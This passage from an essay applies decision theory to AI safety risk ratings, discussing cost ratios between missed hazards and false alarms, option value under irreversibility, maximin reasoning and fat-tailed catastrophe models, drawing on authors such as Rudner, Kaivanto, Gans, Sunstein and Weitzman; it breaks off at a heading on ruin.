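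The philosopher Carl Hempel later gave the name "inductive risk" to the chance of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argued that scientists take such risks well before they reach a conclusion, including when they choose methods and classify data. One of her examples is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin for two years and looked for tumours. Pathologists have examined the female rats' liver slides at least three times: for the original study, for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and for the paper industry in 1990. Their tumour counts differed each time. The seven pathologists in the 1990 review voted on how to classify some of the growths because they couldn't agree.

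A pathologist will miss some cancers by calling every borderline growth harmless, or raise false alarms by calling them all cancerous. Hiding the rats' doses from the pathologists is a partial remedy at best, because at the two higher doses, where most of the borderline growths appeared, they could also see signs of liver poisoning. The classification also had practical consequences, since Maine relaxed its dioxin regulation after the 1990 review.

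AI evaluators face the same problem when they decide whether a model's answer counts as real help with a dangerous task. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a stricter judge, who flags borderline answers, will measure a higher rate of harm from the same model. So a test result may already be biased upward or downward before anyone rates it.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis requires value judgements, but concluded that scientists should report probabilities instead of accepting or rejecting hypotheses, and let the people who have to act weigh the consequences. Someone might be confident enough in a batch of polio vaccine to give it to a pet monkey but not to a child. A vet and a doctor could therefore use the same probability to make different decisions, which a single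 verdict on the batch wouldn't allow.

Jeffrey considered setting everyone's standard by the user with the most to lose, but rejected this because the verdict would be wrong for all the other users. I think this is a serious problem for worst-case ratings, which also tend to have several users. A company might use one rating to decide whether to release a model, which finding to fix first, and what to tell the public. A ratio of 50 may be right for the release decision but poor for deciding the order of repairs, because many findings with very different probabilities will get the top rating.

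Rudner had anticipated the suggestion that scientists should only report probabilities. He argued that reporting a probability of 2 percent means accepting the hypothesis that it is 2 percent, which requires a value judgement, as accepting any hypothesis does. Jeffrey replied that scientists needn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either. But he considered the objection one of the strongest against his view, and admitted that the view presupposed a satisfactory theory of probability.

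Advisers who can't give a probability can still weaken their claims until the evidence clearly supports them. They might report only that they could not rule out a level, or that a model is High if one accepts a certain chance of error. Similarly, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change distinguishes six states of knowledge in its guidance and asks authors to give a full probability distribution only in the best-understood one.

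This avoids a lot of false precision, but Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, argue that scientific enquiry involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve, including one between saying more and avoiding error. "We could not rule out Critical" is very unlikely to be wrong, but a decision-maker who hears only that can't tell whether the chance is 2 percent or 40 percent. With evenly growing costs, a 2 percent chance justifies the top rating only if k exceeds 49, while a 40 percent chance justifies it if k exceeds 1.5.

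### Whether a rating is an estimate or a decision

The four probabilities in the example are an estimate, but choosing a colour to summarise them is a decision that the probabilities alone don't settle. Even choosing Green because it is the median assumes that the two errors are equally bad. Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, defends Rudner's conclusion for policy advisers on practical grounds, partly by generalising his assumption about the form in which scientists have to report their results. A rating scale shows why the form matters, because a rater who has to choose one colour can't leave someone else to judge how bad each error is, as they might if they could publish all four probabilities.

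Whether the rating itself should be biased upward depends on what happens after it. The NRC's managers can add caution later, when they decide how to respond to a colour. When an AI developer's rating automatically determines the safeguards, there may be no later stage, in which case the rating has to account for how much worse a missed danger is than a false alarm. If caution is added at both stages, it is counted twice. Suppose a rater with k = 20 chooses Yellow, and a manager who takes Yellow for a best estimate adds a level to be safe. The finding ends up Red, although both may have thought a ratio of 20 was about right.

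Carrier (2021), in *What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?*, suggests a compromise in which advisers state social values as separate premises, without endorsing them, and work out several policy packages that serve different goals. In the example, a rater could publish the four probabilities and add that the finding should be Green for ratios up to 2.3, White up to 9, Yellow up to 49 and Red above that. Readers could then disagree about how bad each error is without redoing the evaluation. OpenAI did part of this when it said that its High rating for ChatGPT Agent was precautionary, but readers still couldn't tell how likely OpenAI thought it was that the agent had reached the threshold.

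An estimate can still be biased when it is kept separate from the decision. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that limits on acceptable risk may encourage developers to produce artificially low estimates, and recommends that such limits inform decisions without determining them. A high cost ratio does little to correct this bias, because a developer that produces the probabilities can lower them enough to offset the ratio. An independent estimate would probably help more.

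### Kaivanto's three zones

Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, applies similar reasoning to regulators who must decide whether to stop an AI product. He is interested in the weak form of the precautionary principle, on which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection against serious or irreversible damage. His rule depends on the ratio

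(probability that the product is harmless × extra cost of stopping it) ÷ (probability that it is harmful × extra cost of allowing it).

Each extra cost is the cost of the mistake minus the cost of the right decision in the same circumstances. The regulator should stop the product if the ratio is low enough and let it proceed if the ratio is high enough. In between, the regulator should wait and monitor, because new evidence could support either decision. For a product with a 2 percent chance of being harmful, the ratio is 1 when a missed hazard costs 49 times as much as a false alarm, which is the same break-even point as for Red.

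The width of the middle zone depends on how well the available tests separate harmful products from harmless ones. Kaivanto models test scores as two bell curves of equal width, one for each kind of product. Suppose the case for stopping counts as settled when the best cut-off is so strict that even a harmless product would fail 99 times in 100. If the tests give a harmful product a worse score than a harmless one 92 percent of the time, then by Kaivanto's formula the expected cost of a missed hazard must be about 775 times that of a false alarm to settle the case. The ratio falls to about 17 if the tests get the order right 76 percent of the time, and to 1.6 at 56 percent, which is little better than a coin toss. The same ratios, reversed, apply to the case for letting a product proceed.

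When tests are weak, the middle zone almost disappears, and a small difference in expected costs is enough to decide the matter before anyone runs another test. Under poor evidence, this argument can support either precaution or permissiveness, depending on which has the lower expected cost. Kaivanto thinks it also helps explain why debates about AI polarise. People who distrust the science and see the costs differently will end up at opposite extremes, some wanting to remove all restrictions and others wanting to shut AI development down.

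Tests for rare harms are often this weak. Kaur considers using a benchmark of 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench, to tell whether a model gives harmful answers to 0.1 percent of prompts or to an acceptable 0.05 percent. If both rates start out equally likely, finding no harmful answers lowers the probability of the higher rate only from 50 to about 44 percent.

Kaur uses decision theory to set how strong a test's evidence must be. Suppose that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and that the model is equally likely to be either. The evidence must then shift the odds toward "safe" by a factor of 100 before release is the better choice. If an unsafe model gave harmful answers to 1 percent of prompts and a safe one half as often, Kaur's formula would require about 920 prompts in a row without a harmful answer. If the unsafe model's rate were one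 in 100,000, and the safe model's still half that, it would require about 920,000, far more than the 100,000 that Kaur treats as the feasible maximum.

More skilled testing can change this greatly. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a red team (people who deliberately try to make a model misbehave) would succeed against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of safe ones. If such a team failed in three independent attempts, that would be enough to justify release at the same cost ratio. But if the team succeeded equally often against both kinds of model, its failures would be no evidence that a model is safe. A developer that can't settle a rating may therefore gain more from finding a test that distinguishes safe models from unsafe ones than from arguing about k.

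Kaivanto's rule requires the costs to be finite, since an unlimited loss would outweigh any probability above zero. The costs also have to be specific to one measure, because pausing a release, restricting access and adding monitors each have their own false-alarm costs and may create new hazards. When countries phased out refrigerants that damage the ozone layer, for example, some of the substitutes turned out to be toxic to laboratory animals. A regulator still has to compare the overall costs and benefits of the measures that pass the test. Interest groups will dispute nearly all of these numbers.

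Kaivanto thinks nobody can credibly identify the costs of error for general-purpose AI models, because their possible uses are open-ended. He therefore doubts that his model can support regulatory sandboxes for them. A sandbox is a supervised trial of limited size and length, which would keep a narrower product in the middle zone while the regulator learned more.

That may be too pessimistic, because a rater only needs to know whether the ratio is above or below the break-even point. If the top level has a 10 percent chance and every reasonable estimate of k is above 20, the top rating is right under the earlier assumption that costs grow evenly, even if the estimates differ widely. But if the chance could be anywhere from 0.1 to 10 percent, the break-even ratio could be anywhere from 9 to 999, and knowing that k is 20 or even 200 is not enough to determine the rating.

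## Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

The cost-ratio calculations assume a single decision. In practice, a developer can often hold a system back, test it further and decide again. If a release can't be undone but a delay can be ended at any time, waiting may be worth more than those calculations suggest.

### Option value

Two 1974 papers analyzed the value of waiting before making irreversible environmental decisions. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to preserve a virgin redwood forest or clear-cut it when nobody yet knows how much it will be worth to later visitors. Preserving the forest leaves open the option of logging it later, while clear-cutting can't be undone. Arrow and Fisher concluded that planners should reduce the expected benefits of an irreversible choice to reflect the options it destroys.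 Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, used the example of a ring road around Paris that would cut through public forests. He showed that planners who replace uncertain future values with their averages make irreversible choices too often, even if they don't mind risk.

Option value is economists' term for the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known. Suppose a developer can release an AI model now or one period later. The model earns 1 in each of two periods, but it has a 30 percent chance of containing a flaw that will cause an irreversible loss of 5 whenever the model is released.

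- Releasing now is worth 2 − 0.3 × 5 = 0.5.
- If the developer waits one period and finds out whether the flaw exists, it releases only a sound model, which is worth 0.7 × 1 = 0.7.
- If the developer waits and learns nothing, a late release is worth 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.5. The developer would do better not to release at all, which is worth 0.

So waiting is the best choice if it brings information, and a mistake otherwise. The OECD defines this kind of option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Here the information is worth 0.7, the difference between waiting with it and waiting without it. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* gives the matching rule for business investment: commit only when the loss from deferring exceeds the value of the information. Here that loss is 0.5, so the developer should wait.

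Waiting for a test result is better than releasing now only if the test is accurate enough. A test that never flags a sound model, for example, must detect the flaw in more than five out of six flawed models.

Irreversibility matters as much as information. If the loss were 2.5 per period and stopped when the developer withdrew the model, and a period of use or testing would reveal the flaw, releasing now would be worth 0.95, more than waiting. Treich (2000), in *Décision séquentielle et Principe de Précaution*, makes the general point that option value comes from irreversibility and the arrival of information together.

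In the original example, a developer who can't learn anything should release the model if the chance of a flaw is below 40 percent. A developer who will know for certain next period whether the flaw exists should release now only if the chance is below 25 percent. That is substantially more cautious, but a worst-case rule would hold the model back even at 10 or 5 percent, unless someone considered those chances small enough to rule the flaw out.

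### Sunstein's two conceptions of irreversibility

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein used option value as the basis for a rule for regulators, the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, and proposed a separate principle for catastrophes. When a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should accept some sacrifice now, such as a restriction, to be able to prevent it later. The judge Richard Posner, for instance, defended modest early cuts in greenhouse gases because they would provide the option to slow warming more cheaply in future.

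Irreversible harm is hard to define. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), Sunstein points out that every loss is irreversible in a sense, because nobody can get the time back. Permanence alone doesn't call for a special principle, since losing a wisdom tooth is permanent too. He thinks people who worry about irreversible harm have two different things in mind. One is lost flexibility, which option value measures. The other is the loss of something unique, such as a species, that people don't value the way they value money. Sunstein's *Irreversibility* (2010) extends both ideas to public health, including the overuse of antibiotics.

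The two conceptions support different kinds of caution. Lost flexibility justifies extra caution only while there is something left to learn, whereas a species is still irreplaceable after biologists have finished studying it. But Sunstein doesn't derive any particular level of precaution from uniqueness, because unique things aren't infinitely valuable and people regularly trade them off against other things. In the example, uniqueness might be a reason to count the loss as 8 instead of 5. Releasing now would then be worth −0.4, while waiting for a perfect test would still be worth 0.7, because the developer would never release a flawed model.

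Sunstein also discusses a legal argument for assessing harms early. US law requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before going ahead. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, argued in 1989 that skipping the study was itself a harm, because officials are reluctant to tear down what they have already built. AI developers may also be reluctant to withdraw a product that customers are using, which is a reason to settle ratings before release.

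### When the prospect of learning doesn't raise precaution

Expecting to know more later can also be a reason to take more risk now. In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) compare two societies that consume a useful product that may turn out to be toxic. The damage depends on how much each society consumes over two periods. The societies are identical except that only one expects research results before the second period. The question is which one should consume less today.

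Expecting research results has two opposing effects on how much a society should sacrifice now. The society can cut back later if the results are bad, so it has less need to sacrifice today. But its later consumption, and so its exposure to the risk, will depend on what the research finds. That makes its future more uncertain, and prudent people prepare for an uncertain future by consuming less today.

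Larry Epstein had given a general condition in 1980. Better information reduces consumption today if the effect of today's consumption on future welfare is a concave function of the probabilities, and raises it if the function is convex. This is exact but hard to apply. Gollier and colleagues turned it into a condition on people's preferences. If v is the utility of consumption in the second period, the prospect of learning makes people more careful only when

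−v‴/v″ > 2 × (−v″/v′).

The left side measures prudence, the tendency to save more when the future becomes riskier. The right side is twice the usual measure of risk aversion. In the common case where relative risk aversion is a constant γ, prudence is (γ + 1)/consumption and risk aversion is γ/consumption, so the condition reduces to γ < 1. At γ = 2, the society that expects research should consume more of the suspect product today. Gollier and colleagues call their conditions "quite restrictive but plausible", and found that adding an irreversibility constraint did not change the comparison much.

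Economists still disagree about how much this matters. Gollier and Treich concluded that the advice to keep more options open when uncertainty is greater has a weak economic basis, because other effects interfere. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reports that the advice holds more widely than economists had recognised, although it fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another.

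The disagreement is mostly about choices of degree, and the 1974 result is more reliable for all-or-nothing choices. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, is close to an all-or-nothing choice. Deciding how widely to offer a model that the developer still controls is more like deciding how much of the suspect product to consume, so option value is a less reliable argument for caution in that case.

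### Precautions that can't be undone

Money spent on a precaution is often unrecoverable too. Treich gives the example of a project, such as a dam, that costs 500, returns 200 immediately, and one period later returns either 1,000 or nothing, with equal probability. At a discount rate of 10 percent, investing now is worth about 155, while waiting to see which return is coming is worth about 227. If the project were an expensive safety measure and the returns were the harm it prevented, the same calculation would favour delaying the precaution.

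Some economists have argued on these grounds for investing less in cutting greenhouse gases while the science is uncertain. Anthony Fisher, who wrote the redwood paper with Arrow, later observed that in the abstract it isn't clear whether uncertainty about the climate calls for earlier or later investment. A precaution can also create an irreversible risk, as when a country replaces coal with nuclear power. Sunstein would compare the size and likelihood of the irreversible losses on each side. For climate change, he thought the losses from warming were large enough to justify the sunk costs of greater cuts.

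Some AI precautions are more reversible than others. A developer can often reuse a filter built for one model on the next, so much of that spending isn't lost even if the first model turns out to be harmless. But a developer that delays a release by two months can't recover that part of the model's commercial life. The example already counts this loss, because a developer who waits gives up the first period's earnings for good.

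### Economic models of AI adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply this reasoning to a whole economy. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses. If it does, some of the sectors that switched won't be able to switch back. Each year without such a disaster makes society more confident that there won't be one.

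A sector should adopt the new technology once its extra output exceeds μλη times the loss from being stuck with it, where μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive if so, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20 percent chance of disaster, an average wait of 20 years before it arrives, and a 50 percent chance of being stuck. The product is 0.005, or a half-percent chance per year of being trapped in a disaster. If no disaster occurs, μ falls from 20 percent to about 8 percent after 20 years and 3 percent after 40.

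In the model, the damage in each sector would be one to five times that sector's gross output. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8 percent. Faster growth slows adoption because damage is proportional to the technology's power, so a more powerful technology does more harm once a sector can't abandon it.

These long delays depend heavily on the discount rate, which is 4 percent. The damage is permanent and grows with the technology, so its present value is the yearly damage divided by the discount rate minus the growth rate. That is about 71 times the yearly damage at 2.6 percent growth and 500 times at 3.8 percent. The result that faster growth calls for later adoption is more informative than the number of years, but it reverses for sectors where the damage would be small compared with output, which should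 adopt sooner when growth is faster.

Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, noted the same assumption in Arrow and Fisher's work. It is reasonable for a forest, since nobody has to cut it down to learn what it is worth, but people may learn some facts about AI only by using it.

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) compares the two kinds of learning. In "lab learning", tests reveal harm at a fixed rate, however widely the technology is used. In learning by doing, the chance of discovering a harm in the first period equals the share of full adoption, so it is zero if nobody uses the technology. The table applies Gans's model to the earlier example, with perfect lab tests, no discounting, and the loss of 5 split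 into 2.5 per period of use. An immediate full release is best when the chance of a flaw is below the value in the table.

| How knowledge arrives | Release can be withdrawn | Release can't be withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 40% | 40% |
| From tests, whether or not anyone uses the model | 40% | 25% |
| Only from use | 57% | 25% |

The prospect of learning makes the developer more careful in some cases and bolder in others. If only use can reveal the flaw and the developer can withdraw the model, releasing it can be worthwhile even if it would lose money on average in its first period, because the developer will find out whether the model is flawed and can stop if it is.

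In the bottom right cell, a partial release is best when the chance of a flaw is above 25 percent. At a 30 percent chance, the developer should start at about 78 percent of full scale. At 42 percent, where a developer who couldn't learn would release nothing, the developer should start at about 46 percent of full scale. Gans has a similar general result for irreversible adoption, in which learning by doing makes an optimistic planner more cautious, while a pessimistic one may try some adoption in order to learn.

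Gans focuses mainly on harms such as misinformation and lost jobs, which depend on how millions of people respond and are hard to reproduce in a laboratory. He accepts that testing before release works better where laboratory conditions resemble real use, as with drugs. Testing whether a model can break into a hardened browser is closer to the drug case, because an evaluator can do it without releasing the model. His argument for faster adoption is therefore weaker for many of the capabilities AI developers rate.

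His model also assumes that harm grows in proportion to use. Suppose the developer releases its AI model to a tenth of its users for one period, earning a tenth as much, and the trial is certain to reveal any flaw. If the irreversible loss is also a tenth as large, the trial is worth 0.65, nearly as much as waiting for a perfect test, but if a single user could trigger the whole loss of 5, it is worth −0.70. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans recommends small experiments instead of a pause, to identify harms while they can still be limited. This is good advice for harms that shrink with the size of the experiment.

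Acemoglu and Lensman's policy proposal could allow some learning from use. They expect companies to adopt new technology too quickly, because they bear only part of the damage they may cause. They would let sectors with low potential harm adopt it freely and keep the others out until a set date. They call this a regulatory sandbox, using the term more loosely than Kaivanto does. The low-harm sectors could then supply some of the missing evidence, provided that problems there are informative about the more dangerous sectors.

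### Radical optionality

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) propose that governments keep their options open by avoiding restrictive AI rules for now while rapidly building the ability to regulate well later. Governments would require reports from developers, protect whistleblowers, fund model evaluations, hire experts and help secure model weights against theft. Winter and Bullock would spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on this. They think AI could bring a change as great as the Industrial Revolution within ten years, and that competent institutions take years to build.

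They reject the strictest precautionary principle, which would ban a technology until someone proves it safe, because a ban may do more harm than the risk it addresses. They also note that rules are hard to change once adopted, so a regulation written in ignorance can be one of the irreversible precautions Sunstein describes. One of their examples is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it, and within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base of a leading model. The bill would not have covered that model.

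Most of these measures produce information, which is what makes waiting valuable. But they preserve the government's options better than everyone else's. If a released model causes irreversible harm within weeks, a well-staffed agency may understand exactly what happened but be unable to do anything about it. Winter and Bullock recognise a version of this problem when they discuss theft, since a developer can delay a dangerous model only if nobody has already stolen the weights.

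They also favour "if-then" rules, which take effect when a specified trigger occurs. These avoid early restrictions, but someone still has to judge whether the trigger has occurred, which is as hard as any other rating when tests are inconclusive. Bullock (2026) concedes that people confident that strict regulation would do more good than harm will find the proposal insufficient, though he thinks they should still prefer it to the status quo. Critics on the other side worry that an agency with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock would rely on oversight by elected officials, which they admit won't remove the risk entirely.

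### What a precautionary rating should include

If option value is the reason for rating a finding above the best estimate, the rating should be provisional. Treich describes a precautionary measure as a "prudent and temporary decision" for managing a current lack of scientific information. A rating that nobody plans to revisit doesn't fit that description, however uncertain the original evidence was.

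The rater should name a test that could change both the rating and the decision. In the original example, a release in the second period is worthwhile only if the chance of a flaw has fallen below 20 percent. A test that could at best lower it from 30 to 26 percent would not change the decision, so waiting for it would be worth nothing. Kaur's calculations showed that many tests for rare harms are about that weak.

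The rating also needs a deadline, because the test may never happen. Waiting is worth 0.7 times the chance that the developer will have its answer after one period, so it is better than releasing now only if that chance is above 71 percent. A high rating can make the test less likely, since the safeguards remove much of the developer's reason to pay for it. If the deadline is published, outsiders can hold the developer to it.

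A useful entry might read: "We rate this risk high because we could not rule it out. By 1 March, an outside team will test whether the model can exploit 20 recently disclosed flaws. If it exploits fewer than three, we will lower the rating." OpenAI's handling of Astra came closest to this among the cases described earlier.

If the date passes without a result, the rater can set a new one, but only with a good reason to expect an answer this time. Otherwise, the rater should remove the part of the margin based on option value. The rating may still deserve to be high because missing a hazard would be so much worse than raising a false alarm. The rater would then have to defend it on that basis, stating how many times worse, and no longer as a temporary measure.

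## Catastrophic harm with unknown probability

The methods described so far need a probability, or at least a range. People don't agree on a probability for the AI harms they fear most, such as human extinction. Some philosophers and lawyers conclude that decision makers in this position should guard against the worst possible outcome rather than average over all of them.

### Maximin and its conditions

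The maximin rule is to choose the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, discusses an example by the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Option A will either pay you $100 or get you shot. Option B will either pay you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea how likely each outcome is, B looks sensible, and maximin recommends it.

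Gardiner didn't defend the rule for every decision. He borrowed three conditions from John Rawls, who had used maximin in his theory of justice, and argued for precaution when all of them hold:

- decision makers have no reliable probabilities;
- they care little about what they could gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees;
- the alternatives have possible outcomes that they can't accept.

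He also required the threat to be credible, so a merely imaginable disaster isn't enough.

Whether a safety rating meets the second condition depends on what the rating triggers. If the top rating requires a few weeks of extra testing, the developer gives up little by choosing it. If it stops a product that would save many lives, the condition is not met, however bad the worst case is.

The economist John Harsanyi attacked Rawls's use of maximin three decades before Gardiner defended it. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, imagined a New Yorker choosing between a dull, badly paid job at home and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight the next day. Going could end in death in a plane crash, which is worse than the worst outcome of staying, a poor job. Maximin therefore rules out Chicago, however unlikely the crash and however good the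 job. Harsanyi thought maximin gives reasonable advice only where maximising expected utility, the probability-weighted average of how good the outcomes are, would give nearly the same advice.

His example breaks two of Gardiner's conditions, since people know roughly how often planes crash and the better job matters a great deal. But his general claim helps explain why the conditions work. Suppose a risky action brings a gain g if it goes well and a loss L if it doesn't, while caution brings neither. Caution has the higher expected value when the probability of the loss exceeds g/(g + L). If the gain is a ten-thousandth of the loss, that threshold is about one in 10,000. When the potential gain is tiny compared with the loss, almost any credible probability exceeds the threshold, so nobody needs to estimate it. Maximin then gives the right answer mainly because the stakes are so lopsided,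 and ignorance of the probability would not be enough to justify it.

Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, doubts that regulators ever lack probabilities entirely. People who take the New York subway are acting as if a terrorist attack that day is very unlikely, even if they refuse to give a number. A regulator who does nothing about a new technology is similarly acting as if it is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Gardiner's credibility requirement also relies on probabilities, because deciding which threats are credible enough means judging how likely they are.

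Sunstein replies that these implied probabilities may be worthless. Someone could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about strangers and mysterious noises, but the dogs still face uncertainty. He asks what basis anyone would have for choosing between 10, 20, 40 and 60 percent as the chance that AI will cause horrific harm within 50 years.

He accepts, though, that complete ignorance is rare. Regulators can more often give a range, such as 1 to 5 percent, without knowing where in it the probability lies. If the harm from a wrong rating grows in proportion to the size of the error, as in the earlier calculations, then at a probability of 1 percent the top rating is right when a missed hazard is more than 99 times as bad as a false alarm. At 5 percent, it is right when the ratio is more than 19. So a rater who thinks the ratio is 200 should choose the top rating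 wherever in the range the probability lies, and one who thinks it is 10 should choose a lower rating. If the ratio is between 19 and 99, the answer depends on how the rater feels about not knowing the probability.

A cautious rater in that middle range would assume 5 percent. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* calls this ambiguity aversion and distinguishes it from risk avoidance, which gives worse outcomes extra weight even when their probabilities are known. The difference affects how long a high rating should last. Better evidence narrows the range and so weakens the case for a high rating based on ambiguity aversion, but a risk-avoiding rater may keep the same margin indefinitely.

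### Sunstein's case for catastrophic precaution, and its limits

Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, proposed taking precautions against worst-case scenarios whenever catastrophe is possible. He argued that people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, that politicians put off precautions with immediate costs and distant benefits, and that the probabilities may be unknown. The first two reasons are about correcting mistakes, so they don't justify rating a finding above the best estimate if the rater has already given catastrophe its proper weight and isn't delaying.

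In his 2024 paper, Sunstein returns to unknown probabilities and names AI as a possible case. He thinks maximin has serious problems when eliminating the worst case would impose high costs and risks, give up large benefits or possible "miracles", or create new risks of unknown probability. The last problem is related to his earlier argument that precaution contradicts itself. For AI, he expects that eliminating the worst cases would also sacrifice extraordinary gains in money, health and safety.

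He gives the example of a technology that would bring at best $2 billion a year and at worst lose $10 million. Regulators following maximin would ban it. He would probably allow it, because a $10 million loss is tolerable. He recommends asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much people would lose by eliminating the worst case. Regulators can often answer both questions roughly without probabilities.

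Maximin is also a poor guide to spending. Sunstein imagines a society facing 10, 20 or 1,000 possible catastrophes of unknown probability, and as many lesser hazards with known probabilities of up to 90 percent. If it follows maximin, it may spend everything on the first catastrophe and have nothing left for a very bad outcome that is almost certain. A safety team with a limited budget faces the same problem if it follows maximin.

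Even so, his conclusion is fairly close to that of the people he criticises. When the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, he considers strong protective measures reasonable, including for AI: "if we end up taking too many precautions, well, so be it." This is hard to reconcile with his worry about lost benefits, because he doesn't say how many precautions would be too many.

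*Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (Tokson, 2024), a Lawfare article, calls AI a prime example of a technology that deserves a maximin strategy, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The computer scientists behind the publication AI Snake Oil had argued that governments shouldn't base policy on estimates of AI extinction risk. Tokson replies that governments already regulate risks from climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without precise probabilities.

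He also thinks people can roughly estimate the AI risk by dividing the route to extinction into stages: someone develops AI more capable than humans, its developers fail to align it with human interests, and humanity dies out as less capable species have before. Each stage has some precedent, such as AI beating people at chess and Go, existing systems misbehaving, and invasive species wiping out native ones. Multiplying the estimates for the stages gives the probability of extinction by this route.

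If the precedents are strong enough to support a probability estimate, Tokson doesn't need maximin. He cites a survey in which, by his account, most AI experts gave at least a 10 percent probability to extinction or an equivalent outcome. At 10 percent, precaution is worthwhile if a missed hazard is more than nine times as bad as a false alarm, and few people would dispute that extinction is. If the precedents are too weak to support an estimate, maximin becomes relevant, but so does Gardiner's condition that there be little to gain by taking the risk. That condition is hard to meet for AI as a whole. It is easier to meet for the kind of law Tokson had in mind, such as California's SB 1047, which he supported, because the bill's basic safety requirements would have sacrificed much less than a ban.

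### Fat tails

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) kept the ordinary method of averaging over outcomes and showed that extreme outcomes can dominate the average. He was mainly concerned with warming, but he listed "runaway computer systems" among about half a dozen other possible disasters of comparable scale.

A distribution has a fat tail if outcomes become less likely only slowly as they become more extreme. Not knowing enough about a distribution can make its tail fatter. Suppose future economic growth follows a bell curve, but people have to estimate the curve's width from limited data. Averaging over all the possible widths gives a Student's t distribution, which looks like a bell curve in the middle but has fatter tails. On a bell curve, the chance of a result more than 4.6 standard deviations below the middle is about one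 in 470,000. On a t curve of the same scale with ten degrees of freedom, a measure of how much people know, it is about one in 2,000. More data will thin the tail, but no finite amount will turn the distribution back into a bell curve, because catastrophes are too rare to provide many observations.

The second part of the argument is that a given loss hurts people more the poorer they are. In Weitzman's model, an extra unit of consumption is worth C^(−η) to someone who consumes C, where η measures aversion to risk. If Y is the logarithm of C, that equals e^(−ηY), which grows exponentially as Y falls. The probability of a very low Y shrinks much more slowly, so the product of the two grows without limit, and so does the amount society should give up today for one guaranteed unit of consumption in the future. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem.

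He didn't take the infinity literally. He set a minimum level of consumption using λ, the rate at which society would trade consumption for a lower chance of catastrophe. Studies of how people value their own lives suggest a λ of about 100 times a person's consumption, but the figure for civilisation could be much higher. With η = 2, his formulas imply that society should give up a share pλ/(1 + pλ) of its consumption to remove a catastrophe of probability p. For a probability of 0.5 percent, that is 83 percent of consumption if λ is 1,000 and 33 percent if λ is 100. The model gives a clear reason to take extreme outcomes seriously, but how much society should give up depends on λ, whose value is unknown.

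Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, agreed that tails can matter a lot but thought the dismal theorem needed very special assumptions. He used the example of deciding how far from a fault line people may build. Planners might start with earthquakes that have at least a 1 percent chance each year, choose 100 metres, and then consider progressively rarer earthquakes. If the best distance stops changing, the tail is important but the planners still have an answer. If it keeps growing, to 200, 400 and then 1,000 metres, no distance is best. Nordhaus called this second case strong tail dominance, and the dismal theorem is an example of it.

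In Nordhaus's simplified version, strong tail dominance requires risk aversion to exceed one plus the tail's exponent, where a lower exponent means a fatter tail. To estimate the exponent, he looked at falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. The exponent was about 2.4 for the worst disasters, in which output fell by more than 70 percent. Risk aversion would then have to exceed 3.4, but Weitzman had suggested a value of 2.

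These data are reassuring about wars and depressions but less so about a global catastrophe. A country whose economy collapsed after 1950 could still trade with other countries or receive aid from them, and the sample contains no global collapse.

A better argument is that the dismal theorem doesn't consider whether any policy would reduce the risk. Nordhaus points out that if nobody can stop the largest asteroids, the damage they would do has no bearing on what anyone should do about asteroids. Similarly, a possible catastrophe is a reason to give a finding a higher rating only if the safeguards that come with that rating make the catastrophe less likely. If they don't, it may be a reason to design better safeguards.

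A best estimate should also include much of the effect of a fat tail, so a rater who adds back rare, severe outcomes that someone left out corrects an error without biasing the rating upward.

### Ruin

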